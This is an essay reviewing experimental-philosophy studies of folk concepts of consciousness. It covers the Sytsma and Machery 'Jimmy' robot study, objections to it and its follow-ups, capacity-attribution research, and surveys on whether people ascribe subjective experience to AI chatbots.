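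The best evidence that people sometimes do mean the group itself comes from *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions* (Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues, 2014), which Knobe co-authored. In it, 116 Yale students and faculty read short stories in which a group and its members could have different mental states. In one, some members of a community association want punk at an event and cannot stand classical music, others want classical and dislike punk, and the association settles on classic rock. Different participants rated whether the association, any member, or each member preferred classic rock. In stories of this kind, participants agreed much more that the group had the state than that any member had it (F(2, 114) = 91.6, p < .001), and their mean rating for the group was above the midpoint.

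Another story worked in the other direction. The members of an organisation that fights the death penalty set up a history society with exactly the same membership. Participants were less willing to say that the society wanted to fight the death penalty than to say that its members did.

Jenkins and colleagues wrote these stories to separate the group from its members, so they show that people can ascribe a state to the group alone. This doesn't refute Phelan and colleagues' claim, which was about what people generally do. The examples also involve preferring, wanting and knowing how to build a space shuttle, which are not the states at issue with "feeling". A closer test would describe an association that has been publicly humiliated although none of its members minds, and ask whether the association is embarrassed and whether it feels embarrassed.

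## Do robots make a better test than companies?

When people say that Acme is upset, they may be talking about its staff. A robot has no staff, so a sentence about a robot avoids that problem. Sytsma and Machery proposed robots for a different reason at the end of their 2009 paper. A robot can do some of the same things as a person, in the same room and with the same objects, so researchers can describe the two in identical words and see whether people still treat them differently.

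If the robot is as unlike a person as a company is, people may deny it feelings just because of what it cannot do. But they will probably grant a robot that is too much like a person everything they would grant a person, and the experiment will show no difference between the two. Sytsma and Machery's example of a robot that is too similar was Data, the android in Star Trek: The Next Generation. They wanted one that could do a task that, in a human being, would indicate seeing red or feeling pain, but that was different enough that people with the concept of phenomenal consciousness would probably doubt it had any experiences. They chose a fairly simple robot that does not look human.

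To check that they had struck the right balance, they planned to try their descriptions on philosophers. They expected most philosophers to use the concept and so answer that the human saw red and felt pain but the robot did neither. Preliminary results supported this expectation.

Because they had the philosophers' answers, Sytsma and Machery could also ask whether ordinary people have the same intuitions about these states as philosophers do, instead of whether ordinary people have the concept. This question is easier to answer, but people can share a concept and still disagree about where it applies. For example, two people who both know what a fish is may disagree about whether a seahorse is one.

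Sytsma and Machery admitted that people could still assume that the human can do things the robot cannot, but they hoped that spelling out the behaviour of both would leave less room for this assumption.

### Jimmy and the red box

The robot study followed in Sytsma and Machery's *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, a preprint from September 2009 that appeared in Philosophical Studies in 2010. They called the robot Jimmy and, as Sytsma later explained, chose its picture to resemble a slimmed-down Shakey, a famous 1960s robot from the Stanford Research Institute.

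In the set-up Wyrwa describes, participants read about either the robot or a human, who had to find a red box among red, blue and green ones and put it in front of a door. In one version, the agent succeeded. In the other, the red box gave the agent an electric shock, and the agent did not try to move it again. Participants then answered "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Jimmy feel pain?", or the same question about the human, on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"), with 4 marked "not sure".

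| Mean answer | Ordinary people | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Human saw red | 5.98 | 5.90 |
| Human felt pain | 6.15 | 6.44 |
| Robot saw red | 5.15 | 3.48 |
| Robot felt pain | 2.54 | 2.02 |

Every mean differed significantly from 4. Ordinary people thought the robot saw red but did not feel pain, while philosophers tended to deny both. Sytsma and Machery reasoned that if phenomenal consciousness were obvious from one's own experience of seeing red and feeling pain, ordinary people would treat the two states alike. Since they did not, Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people do not conceive of subjective experience as philosophers do.

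The philosophers disagreed with each other more than this suggests. Their mean rating for the robot's seeing was 3.48, only half a point below "not sure", and the standard deviation of 1.94 is so large that some of them must have answered on the "yes" side. Like ordinary people, they were more willing to credit the robot with seeing than with pain, but the difference between the two ratings was about 1.5 points for philosophers and 2.6 for ordinary people.

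The basic finding has held up well. It was among the 40 studies that a large replication project in experimental philosophy selected, and ordinary people were again more likely than philosophers to say that the robot saw red. Sytsma and Machery also ran three studies in reply to the philosopher Brian Talbot, who had argued that quick, unreflective answers were the wrong kind of evidence. In the first, participants' answers about Jimmy did not correlate with their scores on a short test of whether people override a tempting wrong answer. In the second, participants took the test before reading about Jimmy, to put them in a reflective frame of mind. In the third, they read the story in a very poor printout, which earlier research suggested would make them think harder. Most participants still said that Jimmy saw the colour, or in the second study, most of those who had got at least one test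 question right. (The colour was now blue, because a few people had taken "sees red" metaphorically.)

### Two states in one robot

The study contains two kinds of comparison, and they support different conclusions. One is between the human and the robot in the same state. Ordinary people rated the human's pain 6.15 and the robot's 2.54, even though both were described as doing the same things. Sytsma and Machery said in 2009 that a difference of this kind would be "initial evidence" that people have the concept. By that standard, the result for pain supports Knobe and Prinz.

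Sytsma and Machery base their conclusion on the other comparison, between seeing red and feeling pain in the same robot. If people deny that the robot feels pain because they think it has no phenomenal consciousness, they should also deny that it sees red.

But this comparison reintroduces functional differences. In the story, seeing red mostly means finding the red box, and Jimmy finds it. Pain usually involves much more than leaving a box alone. A person who gets a shock yelps, lets go, shakes the hand, and may be wary of boxes for the rest of the day. People could therefore accept that Jimmy sees red and deny that it feels pain because it does most of what goes with seeing and little of what goes with pain. Sytsma and Machery had explained the ratings for Acme in much the same way.

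This is only partly a problem for Sytsma and Machery. They believe, roughly, that ordinary people don't sort mental states by whether they feel like anything, and that is true if people sort them by what a robot can do. However, someone who has the concept of a state that feels like something, like the parent of the limping child, could also judge by behaviour. They could take a robot's finding the right box as good evidence of visual experience, but its avoiding a box as poor evidence of pain. The study therefore shows that ordinary people and philosophers answer differently, but not that ordinary people lack the concept.

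Seeing red and feeling pain also differ in other ways. Reuter points out that pain is unpleasant while colour experience is neutral, that pain involves the body while colours seem to belong to objects, and that pain is more private. Wyrwa argues that researchers cannot isolate phenomenal consciousness by testing so few states. On his view, they should test the whole range, including emotions, mental images, thoughts and the sense of self, along with states that are clearly not phenomenal. None of the sixteen papers in his survey did so.

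Wyrwa reports a related reply from David Chalmers, who suggested that people might lack a single concept that covers every phenomenal state but still have separate concepts for what pain is like and what seeing red is like. Wyrwa accepts that this is possible but thinks it changes the subject, because philosophers who call consciousness obvious usually mean consciousness in general.

Fiala, Arico and Nichols say in *You, Robot* (2014) that it is practically a platitude in our culture that robots cannot feel pain or emotion. Sytsma replies that the platitude does not cover seeing, so it fits the results for Jimmy. That is true, but participants who denied that Jimmy felt pain may only have been repeating the platitude. Researchers might have learned more by asking about an unfamiliar kind of agent.

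### Seeing, detecting and experiencing

Sytsma (2018), in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, says the most prominent objection is that the word "see" is ambiguous. In an informational sense, a thing sees red if it can use light to tell red from other colours, as a machine that sorts tomatoes does. In a phenomenal sense, it must also have a visual experience. If ordinary people understood the question in the first sense and philosophers in the second, they were answering different questions, and we can learn little about their concepts from their disagreement.

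Fiala and colleagues suspected that participants said Jimmy saw red because they had no other way to say that it had processed information about the colour. They gave people a list of statements and asked them to choose all that seemed right. The list included "Jimmy detected green", "Jimmy saw green", "Jimmy located the green box" and "Jimmy identified the green box". 28 per cent (7 of 25) chose "Jimmy saw green". When the story was about a human called Timmy, 57 per cent (16 of 28) chose "Timmy saw green".

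Sytsma found the figure for Timmy suspiciously low. Timmy is an ordinary human who has just picked out a green box, so nearly everyone should agree that he saw green, but only half agreed that he had detected it. Sytsma suspected that the list of statements was lowering the numbers. Some statements were about a colour and others about a box, and people who thought "saw" and "detected" meant the same thing might have picked only whichever came first.

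He ran four follow-ups, changing the list step by step:

| Change | Participants (robot and human versions) | Chose "Jimmy saw ..." |
|---|---|---|
| Near-replication with blue as the target colour | 90 | 42% |
| "Saw blue" became "saw the blue box" | 100 | slightly over half |
| "Saw" moved to the top of the list | 85 | a larger majority |
| "Detected" removed | 127 | about 69% |

Sytsma's test statistic implies that 44 of 64 people chose the statement, which gives the last percentage. This was significantly more than half. The rise from 28 to 42 per cent was not significant, so the first follow-up is weak evidence by itself.

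The third follow-up is the best answer to Fiala and colleagues. Participants could say that Jimmy had located, identified or detected the box, and most still said that it saw the box. The fourth is less useful, because Fiala and colleagues would expect more people to choose "saw" once a close alternative was missing. More importantly, none of the follow-ups shows which sense of "see" people had in mind. Someone who uses the informational sense can tick both "saw" and "detected", since both are true.

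In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) tried to remove the ambiguity by changing the verb. In a cross-cultural extension of the Jimmy study, they asked some participants whether the agent experienced red or pain. People again tended to say that the robot experienced red and were reluctant to say that it experienced pain.

This reply would be stronger if "experience" had one clear meaning in everyday English. In their corpus study, Sytsma and Fischer found that outside academic writing the word mostly refers to knowledge, sources of knowledge and public events, as in "ten years' experience" or "a strange experience at the airport". If so, many people may have heard "Jimmy experienced red" as a stilted way of saying that Jimmy came across something red. Reuter gives Sytsma and Ozdemir's result more weight, but suggests that people might answer differently about colours in dreams or hallucinations,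 where there is no red object to think about.

Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, went further and questioned using robots at all. He suggested that asking whether a robot sees red may only make sense to people who already think robots have experiences. He therefore explained the idea of an "experiencer" to participants directly, telling them that people have an inner life and that thermostats, burglar alarms and bread machines do not. He concluded that ordinary people do have a conception of felt qualities, but not the same one as philosophers. Wyrwa, following Sytsma, objects that participants who have just learned a distinction can use it whether or not they had it before. Researchers who explain the concept may therefore end up testing their own explanation, but if they leave it unexplained, participants may misunderstand them.

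### What would a robot need feelings for?

Sytsma and Machery also proposed that ordinary people sort mental states by valence, meaning whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant for whoever is in it. Pain has valence and seeing red does not, which would explain why people deny a robot only the pain. Sytsma abandoned this explanation after further experiments. He now suggests that people think colours are in objects and pains are in bodies. On this view, people accept that Jimmy sees red because the red is in the room, but deny that it feels pain because they think there is none in its metal arm.

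Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan also rejected valence, based on two experiments about smells and emotions. They found that whether people said a simple robot could smell something or feel an emotion depended on what they assumed about the robot's function, not on how pleasant the smell or emotion was. For instance, people might readily grant a sense of smell to a robot that inspects food but see no reason why a robot that stacks boxes would have one.

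If Buckwalter and Phelan are right, the Jimmy study has a confound similar to the one in the Acme studies. Jimmy's job is to find a box of a certain colour, so he needs to see colours but has no obvious need to feel pain. A fairer test would give one robot a job that requires telling colours apart and another a job that requires noticing damage to its own body. If people still said that the first robot saw colours but denied that the second felt pain, it would be harder to attribute the difference to the robots' purposes.

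### From frogs to chatbots

Other researchers have asked about many more capacities and kinds of thing. In a 2007 study that Reuter describes, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked over 1,200 people to compare pairs of characters, such as a frog and a fetus, and say which was more capable of, for example, feeling hunger. The other characters included a baby, a dead person, God and a robot. The researchers then looked for capacities that went together and found two groups, which they called experience and agency, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the answers. Hunger, fear, pain and pleasure belonged to experience, while planning, memory and thought belonged to agency.

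This looks much like the philosophers' division and seems to support Knobe and Prinz. But Gray and colleagues did not ask about seeing colours, the state on which ordinary people and philosophers disagreed about Jimmy. They also had each participant judge a single capacity across many characters. Kara Weisman and colleagues (2017) instead asked each participant to rate one thing, such as a beetle or a robot, on a wide range of capacities. They found three groups of capacities, which they called body, heart and mind. Pain, hunger and fear fell into the body group, pride and embarrassment into the heart group, and seeing into the mind group, alongside remembering and choosing.

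This independently supports the Jimmy result, since people again put seeing and pain in different groups, but it does not settle why. Neither study described what the frog or the beetle was doing, so participants had to rely on their existing beliefs about its body and behaviour. Reuter also cites later research in which people grouped dreaming and vivid imagining more closely with other phenomenal states. People may therefore recognise the felt side of vision when thinking about what goes on inside someone, but overlook it when thinking about a red box.

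AI systems complicate this, because a chatbot can talk about its feelings as fluently as a person. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024, when AI systems were much weaker than they are now. They told respondents that subjective experience means taking in the world from a viewpoint of one's own, and gave perceiving and feeling as examples. The median estimate of the chance that AI systems already had subjective experience was 1 per cent among researchers and 5 per cent among the public. For 2100, the medians were 70 and 60 per cent.

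They also asked whether AI could perform various tasks at a human level without subjective experience. This separates experience from behaviour more directly than the Jimmy study does, because the performance is part of the question. Most of the public thought that AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers did not think it was necessary for any of the listed tasks. Members of the public may therefore take a convincing AI therapist's performance as evidence of experience, while many researchers would not.

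The definition prevents one kind of misunderstanding, but it limits what the survey can show about everyday concepts, just as Peressini's instructions did. It also groups perceiving and feeling together, so someone who thinks an AI system has visual experiences but could never suffer can't express this by giving a single probability for subjective experience.

Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, mentions other recent surveys in which most participants said that ChatGPT was conscious. That is far from a median probability of 5 per cent. The samples and questions differed, but people may also mean very different things when they call a chatbot conscious. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that such a statement can express. For example, a company may call its chatbot caring to attract customers, a user may play along for fun, and someone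 else may sincerely believe the chatbot is conscious, with or without good reasons.

According to Peters, studies of how people attribute consciousness to AI have so far relied entirely on what people say. He suggests also looking at their behaviour, for instance whether someone who denies that a chatbot is conscious still feels guilty after insulting it. That could help researchers tell belief from play or politeness. It would help less with the ambiguity in the Jimmy study, because Peters sets aside answers that come from misunderstanding the question. To find out whether people who call a chatbot conscious mean that it feels something or only that it responds intelligently, researchers would still have to ask about the two separately.
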